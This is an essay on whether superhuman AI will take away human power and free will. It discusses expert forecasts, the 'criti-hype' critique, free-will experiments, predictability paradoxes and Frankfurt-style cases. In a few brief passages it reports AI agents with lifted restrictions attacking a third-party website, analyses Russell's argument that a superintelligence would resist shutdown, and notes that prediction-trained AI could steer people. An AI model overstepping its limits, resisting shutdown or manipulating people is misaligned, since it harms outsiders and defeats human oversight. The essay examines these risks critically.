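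That is the starting point of Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), a post written after the same alarm that provoked Newport. The post argues that an AI needs computing power, energy, money and access rights to hack, acquire resources or improve itself, and that people grant all of these. An AI can only help to start a nuclear war if a government has connected it to the launch system and removed the human decision. On this view, when an agent with broad permissions and no supervision does damage, somebody has managed it badly, and headlines about AI "taking control" shift the blame away from that person.

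This account seems right about who is to blame, but it leaves something out about how much AI can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Newport says OpenAI had removed the agents' restrictions and released them because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He calls that negligent, and Thinking in Public would surely agree. But one careless owner gave the agents computing power and an internet connection, and they used these against a company that had granted them nothing. Even if people grant AI all of its power, the people it is used against may have no say.

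Taking the power back might be harder than granting it. Russell argues in IEEE Spectrum that people could no more switch off a superintelligence than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. The machine would have foreseen the attempt, because it can't reach its goal if it is off. But AlphaGo can place a stone anywhere its opponent can, whereas an AI in a data centre can't control its power switch unless it has gained access to it. A more ordinary difficulty is that hospitals and the tax office may by then depend on the AI, so the people who control the switch won't want to use it. In that case the AI's power to overrule humanity would come less from its intelligence than from people's habit of relying on it, which is where the argument about convenience started.

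The Riemann proof does not by itself show that AI is gaining power over people. Great mathematicians have seldom ruled anyone. Paul Painlevé, one of the few who tried, was prime minister of France twice, for a matter of months each time. Mathematics also suits machines better than almost any other subject. A proof is right or wrong, a computer can check it, an AI can make a million attempts without affecting anyone, and prime numbers don't change when they are studied. Kelly and Benthall said that progress would stall where it needs experiments or new data, and mathematics needs neither. The proof refutes the idea that AI cannot surpass humans in mathematics, but it leaves "thinkism" about as doubtful as before.

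METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar warning about its own measurements. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Most jobs are messier, because they involve other people and no program can score the results. A model that finishes an eight-hour task has done what a new employee or remote contractor could do in eight hours, not what someone who has worked at the company for years could.

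Computer security, however, lies somewhere between mathematics and politics. An agent that tries to break into a system finds out at once whether it has succeeded, so the methods that work for proofs should work fairly well there too. A great deal of power over people now runs through computers. A machine that couldn't talk a voter out of supporting a candidate might still be able to break into the electoral register and delete her name. That would take away her vote without affecting her free will, but it is a more plausible route from mathematical skill to power than persuasion.

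### Forecasts by insiders and outsiders

AI builders' forecasts differ from other people's, as we would expect if the builders overrate AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a "twilight zone" in which most people find AI modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of those who build it fear it could destroy humanity.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic's staff and the American public expect from AI. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of American workers. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered in August, and that the two groups largely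 agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

Forecasters who study the question for a living disagree just as much. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026 they all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

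In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) about an AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

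Part of the gap of more than twenty years comes from differences between the questions, so the gap alone doesn't prove that somebody is badly overconfident. An AI could replace AI researchers without being able to replace every lawyer and accountant. The institute also asked when a majority of a panel would agree that something was true, which might happen years after it became true. The forecasts were also made at different times. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its mind mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic, which came out months after the panel answered.

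Both sides have already misjudged the speed of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by their own numerical measures AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The panel's experts underestimated progress. They expected the longest software task AI could do reliably by the end of 2026 to be about 3.4 hours long, but Mythos had almost reached that length before the survey closed.

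The AI Futures Project has also erred by being too cautious. Less than three months before its November update, its most aggressive model gave odds of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate now implies. Its members change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, a chart posted in 2026, shows them moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. People who revise in both directions and publish their own errors aren't behaving like the cult that Cegłowski describes. But a forecast that can move by more than a year within a few months isn't much use for planning.

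The Anthropic survey can't show which group is right either. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and once there they have a financial stake in it. They also have better information, since they use models that others haven't seen. Of the staff, 59% said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. If much of the staff's work is programming, where a computer can test the result, they may be expecting the rest of the economy to change as their own work has. That would be understandable overconfidence, but programming may also just be the first kind of work to change this much.

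Thinking in Public objects to the percentages that experts give for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An estimate needs a model of the process, similar past cases and data to check it against, and nobody has any of these for extinction. The objection is weaker against a forecast about AI research in 2027, which is based on a model and some data and which everyone can check in thirteen months.

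Predicting such dates perfectly wouldn't show that a forecaster understood what AI will do to people's control over their lives. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to asking about that control when it asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at difficult decisions over the next twenty years. Among its experts, 58.3% expected Americans to get better, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected them to get worse.

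## The charge that the claim serves its makers and belittles people

Forecasts affect people long before anyone can check them. People who expect AI to surpass humanity may trust the companies building it with more money and authority. They may also come to think less of themselves, or decide that resistance is pointless. Critics often combine these complaints, but each needs different evidence.

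### Warnings that pay

O'Sullivan, who teaches in the School of English at University College Cork, made the fullest case that the claim serves its makers in December 2025. He begins by saying it is odd that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. His examples are Altman, who told Congress about the dangers of AI while his company raced ahead, and Elon Musk, who warned of an AI apocalypse while founding companies that bring it closer.

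In O'Sullivan's view, the warning encourages the race to build advanced AI. If a machine might kill everyone, somebody must keep it under control, and its builders seem to be the only people who know how. If less careful rivals are close behind, the careful builder has to build the machine first, which takes enormous investment and few legal restraints. Investors who believe this will accept years of losses, and citizens who believe it may feel unqualified to object. The builders are then left in charge of a danger they created, without having been elected.

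O'Sullivan's best example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon had his job back. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit". The employees may have thought the board was wrong, so the episode is poor evidence about motives. It is better evidence about power, because the board had the legal right to remove its chief executive but couldn't keep him out against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, the main investor.

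O'Sullivan also thinks that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. He mentions warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their every movement, and badly paid moderators who look at images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. He says that governments now aim their strongest rules at hypothetical future systems, but his American example is an executive order that President Trump had revoked almost eleven months before the essay came out. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people to test whether such talk distracts the public. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The warnings could still distract governments, because ministers have limited time.

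O'Sullivan has more in common with the people he criticises than his tone suggests. He too fears that citizens are losing the power to decide their future together, and he writes of "learned helplessness". But he thinks they are already losing that power to companies.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Even people who hate AI companies can help advertise their products. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product but presents them as a danger. If an advertising firm boasts that its software can make people want anything, and a critic repeats the boast in horror, the criticism does the firm little harm because the critic has also told its customers that the software works.

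Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word "criti-hype" with Doctorow's jokes about mind-control rays. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as the guest, extends the term to predictions of AI doom.

Harari's 2018 argument is open to this criticism. Technology companies were already telling advertisers that data would reveal what customers wanted before the customers knew it themselves, and Harari made much the same claim as a warning. The criticism applies less well to Sparrow, who argues only that anyone who expects superintelligence should reconsider building it. That argument would not help sell the technology, though a journalist who left out the condition could still turn it into criti-hype.

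### How much a speaker's interest should count

None of this shows that the predictions are false. A mechanic who says a car needs new brakes will make money from the repair, but the brakes may still be worn out.

Bayes' rule shows how a speaker's interest in a claim should affect a listener's belief in it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and then hears an AI executive predict it. The executive would make this prediction 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because it attracts investors either way. The listener should now put the chance at (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 33%. If an equally well-informed person with nothing to sell would also make the prediction 90% of the time if it were true, but only 30% of the time if it were false, hearing it from her should raise the chance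 from 30% to about 56%.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A speaker's interest in a prediction can make it almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the prediction less likely to be true than it was before anyone spoke, unless the speaker would be more likely to make it if it were false. The same reasoning applies to criti-hype, since ten alarmed critics who all rely on the executive's word add no evidence to it.

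O'Sullivan goes further in calling the prophecy "a strategy for power", which suggests that the prophets don't mean it. Teslo, who has spent time among them, reports that they do mean it. Altman also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded. But sincere people can persuade themselves of whatever suits them, and a company can gain authority from a warning that its chief executive sincerely believes. So the evidence of sincerity casts doubt on O'Sullivan's account of why people give the warnings, but not on his account of what the warnings do.

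The argument from interest also applies to some speakers much more than others. Harari and Sparrow don't build AI, although Harari does sell books about it. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, as does the Future of Life Institute, led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In 2025 the institute called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public wants it. If these organisations got their way, OpenAI could not develop superintelligence or act as its guardian. O'Sullivan could reply that companies repeat the warnings and ignore the call for a halt, which is often true, but that is a criticism of the companies rather than of these organisations.

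The critics have interests too. A lecturer in English has reasons to prefer a world that values literature over computation, and a church has reasons to insist that human beings are special. Having an interest can't be enough to refute someone, because that would rule out everyone in this dispute.

### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that the damage starts with how people describe themselves. At a conference in September 2023, she challenged Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had begun to warn that people could lose control to "superhuman" machines. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio used the word to mean AI that would beat people at a "vast array of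 tasks".

In Vallor's view, that definition already assumes that a human being is a versatile machine for completing tasks. Anyone who grants the assumption will easily believe that a better machine can surpass people, because engineers build better machines all the time. Rockets fly and forklifts lift heavy things, she points out, but nobody calls either of them superhuman. Superman deserves the name because he also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than anyone else.

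Vallor thinks the reduction of people to machines is older than AI. Factory owners have tried for centuries to get workers to see themselves as slow, replaceable machines, and labour movements have fought back with words like dignity and autonomy. Machines have only recently begun to produce language and pictures, which people had thought of as their own, and Vallor fears that people will now accept the old description. Schools have partly prepared them to accept it by training children to produce the expected answer to a test question.

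Vallor's point about the word "superhuman" is weaker than her point about people. The word can describe performance at a task rather than a whole being, as when chess players call their programs superhuman without imagining that the programs enjoy winning. The danger doesn't depend on the word either. A machine that could shut down a country's electricity would be just as dangerous if it had never felt grief. Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting unreliable AI in charge of vital infrastructure is dangerous, so she has no objection to much of the power premise. Machines have become far better at tasks since she wrote, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't bear on whether people are more than the tasks they do.

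Vallor's argument most weakens one step in the arguments about convenience and handover. Krook predicts that it will become illogical for people to make their own important decisions, but this follows only if the whole value of a decision lies in its result. A husband who asks an AI to choose his wife's birthday present may give her something she likes more, but she may have wanted him to spend an afternoon thinking about her. People also still play chess, although computers have beaten the best human players since 1997, because being the best at finding good moves was never their reason for playing.

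Many decisions are like tasks, though. A patient wants the right dose of a drug, and she loses nothing she cares about if a machine works it out. Citizens mostly want their rubbish collected and don't mind who or what schedules the lorries, so Alexander is partly right to call government a service. But citizens also use elections to decide what they want the service to do. If a voter asks an AI which candidate is better, it will need some idea of what she wants from a government, and working that out is a large part of her job as a voter.

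Pope Leo XIV (2026) draws the line between people and machines in nearly the same place in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. It says that machines have no body, don't feel joy or pain, and don't grow through relationships, so they don't know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Responsibility matters most for free will, because a machine can help the voter with every other part of her decision but can't take responsibility for her vote.

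Many warnings about manipulation also belittle people by calling them gullible. But that low opinion may be correct, and only experiments can show how easily a machine can sway people. A gloomy forecast can also come from a high opinion of people. Sparrow objects to people becoming the pets of a kind machine, which implies he thinks they deserve better.

### Whether the future is already settled

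O'Sullivan accuses the industry of making human-level AI seem inevitable. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He describes how such a prediction can fulfil itself. Investors fund the approach they expect to win, young researchers follow the money, governments hesitate to regulate a national champion, and other ways of building AI run short of funds and people. He adds that experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the 1950s.

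That last point is less convincing now that some serious forecasters expect machines to replace the best AI researchers next year. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If the prophecy attracts enough money to fulfil itself, superintelligence may well arrive, and the people who warned about it will have been right regardless of why it arrived.

Leo argues against inevitability without denying the danger. On a flight home from France in September, he told reporters that he was not in "panic mode" but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously (Mares, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*). A month later at the Vatican, he began an address to AI researchers and other experts by saying that the future of AI is not predetermined (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He said that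 because people make the technology, its future depends on their choices, and they have a duty to guide its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them.

Leo comes closest to a charge of hubris when he discusses people who treat AI as a race. He says they risk seeing only the finish line and forgetting everyone they leave behind. He prefers a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control.

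Catholic teaching holds that people have free will, but one can accept what Leo says here without sharing that view. He is denying fate, which a determinist can also deny. Even if the past determines what every government will do about AI, what happens to AI still depends on what governments do.

A harder objection is that many people could each be free to choose and still be unable to change the outcome. If one company stops, its rivals carry on, and its staff may earn less without having changed anything. Roon describes the same problem in organisations that hand over more and more to machines. The process can continue without anyone believing in fate, as long as people believe that others won't stop.

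Leo seems to see this difficulty. He calls the need for institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge of all, because people already know many of the right principles but lack bodies strong enough to apply them. He asks for shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold someone responsible. The 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer is somewhat encouraging, because governments largely carried it out, but few companies made those chemicals and substitutes were on the way. The treaty against biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. AI resembles both cases in some ways. Advanced chips come from very few factories, which makes them easier to control, but software is easy to hide and the rewards for cheating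 could be huge.

He also sets limits that don't depend on how clever machines become. He says decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. He urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also opposes giving AI systems legal personality, because injured people would then face an impersonal entity while the humans responsible were hidden. This fits Sparrow's worry about rulers whom nobody can hold to account. But Leo also calls machines tools, which doesn't guarantee that their owners can control them.

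Someone can reject inevitability and still warn that AI will destroy free will, because a warning usually assumes that people can still do something. Harari wants the race to superintelligence stopped, which suggests he thinks stopping it is possible. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that Tegmark, who fears superintelligence as much as almost anyone, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on the subject. The criticism of inevitability applies better to the insider who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by AI once superintelligence existed. He is helping to build the technology, and he left out the alternative of not building it.

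### Whether it harms people to hear that they have no free will

O'Sullivan and Vallor both assume that what people hear about themselves changes how they behave. Psychologists have tested one version of that assumption by telling people they have no free will and then giving them a chance to cheat.

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known experiments in 2008. In one, 30 students read a passage from a book by Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Half read a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, and the others read one that did not discuss free will. Everyone then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The researchers told the students that a fault in the program would show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read the argument against free will pressed it less often. In the other experiment, people read a series of statements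 and then took a test, and some of them marked their own answers and paid themselves for each correct one. Among these, the people who had read statements against free will took more money.

Vohs and Schooler suggested that disbelief in free will might provide "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes". Later experiments seemed to support this. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, list studies in which texts against free will made people more aggressive, more prejudiced and less helpful. A more welcome finding was that people who doubted free will were also less keen to punish offenders for revenge.

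Then other researchers began to repeat the work and often failed to find the same effects. A large project that re-ran 100 psychology studies did not reproduce the cheating result. Another team tried with 621 people, giving some of them an easier text and a better questionnaire in case confusing materials had hidden the effect. Readers of the argument against free will still cheated no more than anyone else. People also normally slow down after making a mistake, and an earlier study had found that they did so less after reading Crick. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, used the same text and task with a larger sample and couldn't reproduce that finding.

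Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Journals tend to publish striking results, so the published experiments alone would exaggerate the effect. Schooler was a co-author, which is to his credit. They found that the texts do weaken belief in free will, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 38th place, counting from the most sceptical. But they found no evidence that this changes how people behave. Effects on behaviour had shown up mainly in small experiments, which are the most likely to produce flukes.

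This is good news for anyone who wants to argue about free will in public, including Harari, but it doesn't support his claim that believers are the easiest people to manipulate. In one of the earlier studies, people who read arguments against free will went along with the group more, which suggests the opposite, though that result deserves the same suspicion as the others.

The experiments can't show that the message is harmless in every form. Reading a page of Crick is very different from hearing the same thing for twenty years, and a small change in belief might not affect behaviour even if a large one would. Participants also read that nobody has free will, whereas the claim about AI is that people have it now and a machine will take it away. Hearing that might make people careless or lead them to guard their free will.

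Genschow and colleagues also separate belief in free will from self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can carry out a particular task. Talk about AI may do its harm by weakening self-efficacy. A voter can believe firmly in free will and still conclude, after reading enough articles about unbeatable algorithms, that she can't tell a true story about Baker from a false one. She might then stop trying to check. The cheating experiments didn't test for this effect.

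## The philosophical reply that being predicted or influenced is not being unfree

People can lose confidence in their free will and still have it. Many philosophers would say that the alarm about AI confuses losing free will with doubting it, being predicted, or being influenced. People have always predicted and influenced one another's choices. An AI that does this better doesn't make anyone unfree unless it also does something worse, and what counts as worse depends on what free will is.

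### What an AI would have to do

Free-will sceptics reply that AI cannot destroy free will because people have none. Harari calls free will a myth, so he has to accept this reply.

For a libertarian, successful prediction would be evidence that free will was never there. Suppose an AI predicts the votes of people who are completely torn between Adams and Baker. If nothing settled their choices in advance and each was equally likely to go either way, the AI would get 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts. If it did so every week, something must have settled those choices beforehand. The AI's success would show that these people already lacked freedom, at least when they made these choices, and not that the AI had taken it away.

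Ordinary predictive success would prove much less. If an AI is right about a voter 80% of the time, she may simply have an 80% chance of choosing Adams, which leaves her choice open. Some libertarians also think a person of settled character can act freely and predictably, as long as she formed that character through earlier choices that were not determined. Scientists have claimed for decades that their experiments reveal decisions in brain activity before people are aware of making them. The philosopher Marcelo Fischborn thinks neuroscience could in principle undermine libertarian free will, but that these experiments haven't done so.

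An AI could take libertarian freedom away from someone who had it only by determining her choice. If it just raised the odds of her choosing Baker over Adams from 50% to 90%, she could still have chosen Adams. A libertarian may therefore have to call her free despite the AI's strong influence, which suggests that people care about more than whether a choice is open.

Compatibilists don't mind that her choice has causes, so they have to say which causes are objectionable. Most of what follows concerns their answer.

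### Why a correct prediction forces nobody

Suppose an old friend of the voter has heard her complain about hospital waiting lists for years. Adams promises to shorten them, so the friend predicts she will vote for Adams, writes the name on a piece of paper and puts it in a drawer. The voter chooses Adams, as she would have done if the friend had written nothing. Her vote made the prediction correct but wasn't caused by it.

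If the friend knows that the voter will choose Adams, it follows that the voter will do so, since nobody can know something false, but it doesn't follow that she has to. Confusing these two conclusions can make prediction seem incompatible with freedom. Historians know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but their knowledge didn't make him cross it.

The friend also predicted the vote correctly by following the voter's reasons. If Adams had dropped his promise about hospitals, the friend would have expected a different vote. Being easy to predict can therefore be a sign that someone's choices follow from what she cares about. If a voter tossed a coin in the booth, neither her friend nor any computer could predict her vote, but she would have no more control over it.

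Replacing the friend with a machine doesn't seem to change most people's judgment. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, imagine a lightweight cap that lets neuroscientists see all of a person's brain activity and know what she will decide before she does. *It’s OK if ‘my brain made me do it’* (2014) reports experiments with stories of this kind, including one in which neuroscientists could predict decisions with 100% accuracy. Most people didn't see this as a threat to free will unless the story also made them worry that somebody would manipulate the person. The majority could be wrong about what free will requires, but these results are evidence against the claim that prediction by machines would destroy free will as people ordinarily understand it.

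### When the voter hears the prediction

Unlike a prediction left in a drawer, one the voter hears can change what she does. Suppose an AI tells her whom she will vote for, and her policy is to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, thinks most people would say they could adopt such a policy and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

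She votes for Baker if the AI announces Adams, and for Adams if it announces Baker. No name it announces can be right, however much information the AI has about her. But the AI may still be able to predict her vote. If it is going to announce Adams, it can first print "Baker" on a slip of paper and seal it in an envelope. That prediction will be correct as long as nobody shows it to her before she votes.

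The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that this kind of case revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. But machines can behave this way too. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a box that turns on a green light when given the prediction "red" and a red light when given the prediction "green". The box is simple enough for a child to build from a kit, and nobody would think it had free will.

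Dorst compares the puzzle to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite. A faster computer wouldn't help in either case, because the problem comes from feeding the answer back into the thing it describes.

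The paradox doesn't refute determinism either. Someone outside the universe who knew its laws and its state at one moment could work out what the AI would announce and how the voter would respond. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes that the paradox has no bearing on determinism and shows only that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it. Dorst, however, thinks it shows that the laws of nature summarise what happens instead of making it happen. If Dorst is right, determinism looks less like a force acting on the voter, but an example involving a box with two lights is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

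Always doing the opposite of what is predicted isn't much of a freedom. If Baker's campaign finds out about the voter's policy, it only has to tell her that she will vote for Adams. She would then be easier to control than almost anyone, because she would be responding only to the announcement, not to the candidates.

She would do better to ask why the AI made its prediction. If it predicts that she will choose Adams because she cares about hospitals, she may be happy to prove it right. If it predicts that she will choose Baker because stories about crime frighten her, she may decide that she doesn't want to vote out of fear. A prediction can give her a kind of control she didn't have before, but only if somebody shows it to her, and a company that sells predictions about her to a campaign has little reason to do so.

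### Announcements that come true

Forecasters usually announce probabilities instead of certainties, which can make an honest announcement possible but doesn't always. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a rebel called Bob and a machine that predicts his actions with 99% accuracy when he doesn't see its predictions. If Bob hears that he has a 50% chance or more of doing something, he doesn't do it. If he hears a lower figure, he does. The machine can't announce a correct probability to him, because his actual chance of acting drops from 100% to 0% when the announced figure reaches 50%.

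Suppose the voter responds more gradually. The more likely the AI says she is to choose Adams, the less likely she becomes to do it. If p is the probability that the AI announces and f(p) is the probability that results, her response might be:

f(p) = 1 − p

If the AI announces 80%, the real chance falls to 20%. If it announces 30%, the real chance is 70%. Only an announcement of 50% is correct, because p = 1 − p has only one solution, 0.5. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, a value that the function leaves unchanged.

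In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that there is always a forecast that will come true even after people react to it, as long as their reaction changes with the forecast continuously, without sudden jumps. They were answering a doubt that went back at least to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct economic forecasts were impossible because people would act on them and so change the economy.

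*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the proof with a drawing. The announced probability runs along the bottom of a square, from 0 to 1, and the resulting probability runs up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every announcement that comes true. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square has to touch the diagonal somewhere. Bob's line avoids the diagonal because the pencil has to leave the paper at 50%.

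The figure doesn't have to be 50%. Suppose some voters like to help whoever is behind, so that Adams's share of the vote is 66% minus a fifth of the share a pollster announces for him. If the pollster announces 55%, Adams gets 66% minus 11%, which is 55%. The poll is correct even though every voter has read it and some have changed their votes because of it, and nobody has lost the ability to vote the other way.

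Even if a correct announcement exists, pollsters may never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 proofs assume a forecaster who knows how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast.

AI could make that search easier. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a program can learn from the results of its past announcements to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the response, provided it may choose some forecasts at random. Suppose the machine tells Bob 49% on half of all days, chosen at random, and 50% on the others. He acts when he hears 49% and refuses when he hears 50%, so he acts half the time, which is close to the average forecast. But anyone who separated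 the two kinds of day would see that the machine was badly wrong on both.

Perdomo also gives an example in which a forecast that is right on average leaves far more uncertainty than one that is slightly wrong. Whenever the forecaster announces a probability of 50% or less, the event becomes one percentage point more likely than announced, and whenever the forecaster announces a higher figure, it becomes one point less likely. The forecaster can be right on average by announcing 50% or slightly more, but every outcome is then close to a coin toss. If the forecaster announced 0% instead, the forecast would be off by one point, but the announcement would change what people do so that the event happened only 1% of the time.

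Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning (finding out what people will do) from steering (changing people so that they fit the forecast better). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that even scoring methods designed to reward honest forecasts can give the best score to a forecast that won't come exactly true. A company that trained an AI only to predict accurately could unintentionally end up with one that made people more predictable.

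This is the best reason to worry about prediction itself. But the threat to the voter's freedom would come from the steering, and some steering is harmless. For example, a forecast that Adams is nearly certain to win may keep his supporters at home and make the result closer, as *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) notes. Those supporters have acted on a fact that bears on whether voting is worth the trouble.

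### Power that is never used

An AI might be ready to steer the voter but never do so. Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) presents a thought experiment about this kind of case, which Fischer later adapted to an election. The paper attacks the principle, then accepted by nearly everyone, that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise.

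In Frankfurt's version Black does the watching himself, but Frankfurt says in a footnote that a machine would do just as well. Suppose an AI is ready to make the voter choose Adams if she is about to choose Baker. Frankfurt suggests that a person's face might always twitch before one decision and never before the other, so the AI could watch for a sign like that without knowing the whole future. The voter thinks about hospitals and chooses Adams on her own, so the AI does nothing.

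She could not have chosen Baker, but Frankfurt says she is exactly as responsible as she would have been without the AI, because it played no part in her decision. Without it, she would have made the same choice for the same reasons. He proposes a weaker principle instead, that a person isn't responsible for something if she did it *only* because she could not have done otherwise.

One of several objections to the example is that the voter did have an alternative, since she could have shown the sign, such as a twitch, that would have triggered the AI. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the flicker objection and gives the reply that a twitch isn't a decision, and that it is hard to see how her responsibility for a vote could depend on whether she could have twitched.

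David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a more serious problem. If the sign shows for certain what she will decide, something has already settled her decision, and a libertarian will deny that she is free. If the sign is only a rough guide, she might choose Baker when the AI doesn't expect it, so she could have done otherwise. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers an example designed to avoid this problem. A process begins in a person's brain that will produce a particular decision at a set moment, unless he makes the same decision on his own at that moment. Nobody has to predict his decision, and his own thinking can be as undetermined as a libertarian requires.

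Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that, given what it means to act, a device can't make someone perform an action she has no way of avoiding. On this view, if the AI took over, the resulting vote wouldn't be something the voter did. That may well be right, but it is little comfort to the voter, who could have avoided voting for Adams only by ceasing to act at all.

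Frankfurt's case seems to refute the principle he attacked, but Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that it doesn't establish that responsibility is compatible with determinism. The AI never intervenes, whereas in a deterministic world the causes of the voter's choice operate throughout her thinking. Richard Holton adds, in notes for a philosophy course at MIT, that Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, not freedom. If free will is the control that makes people answerable for what they do, the AI's unused power doesn't take it away. Anyone who takes "free" to mean having several options open has to say that the voter was unfree but responsible.

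The power can still dominate her in the political sense, and it can affect her decision if she knows about it. Frankfurt describes a man who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty for not doing it. If he panics, forgets his own decision and obeys, he isn't responsible for the act. If he acts on his original decision, he is responsible, even if he would otherwise have given in to the threat. A voter who knows about the AI could be in either position. If she chooses Adams because she is terrified of what the AI will do otherwise, it has influenced her vote without switching on the device.

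An AI that watched a million people might need to intervene with only 30,000 of them. If Frankfurt is right, the other 970,000 would have chosen freely. But the people the AI changed would also feel they had decided for themselves, so none of the million could tell which group they were in, and all of them could reasonably want the AI gone.

### Pereboom's four cases

Frankfurt's example makes freedom depend on what actually produces a choice. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that this leads to trouble for compatibilists. If they admit that manipulation takes away responsibility, he thinks they must admit that ordinary causes do too. He asks readers to consider four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage:

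1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he begins to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. Years later, this leads him to the same decision.
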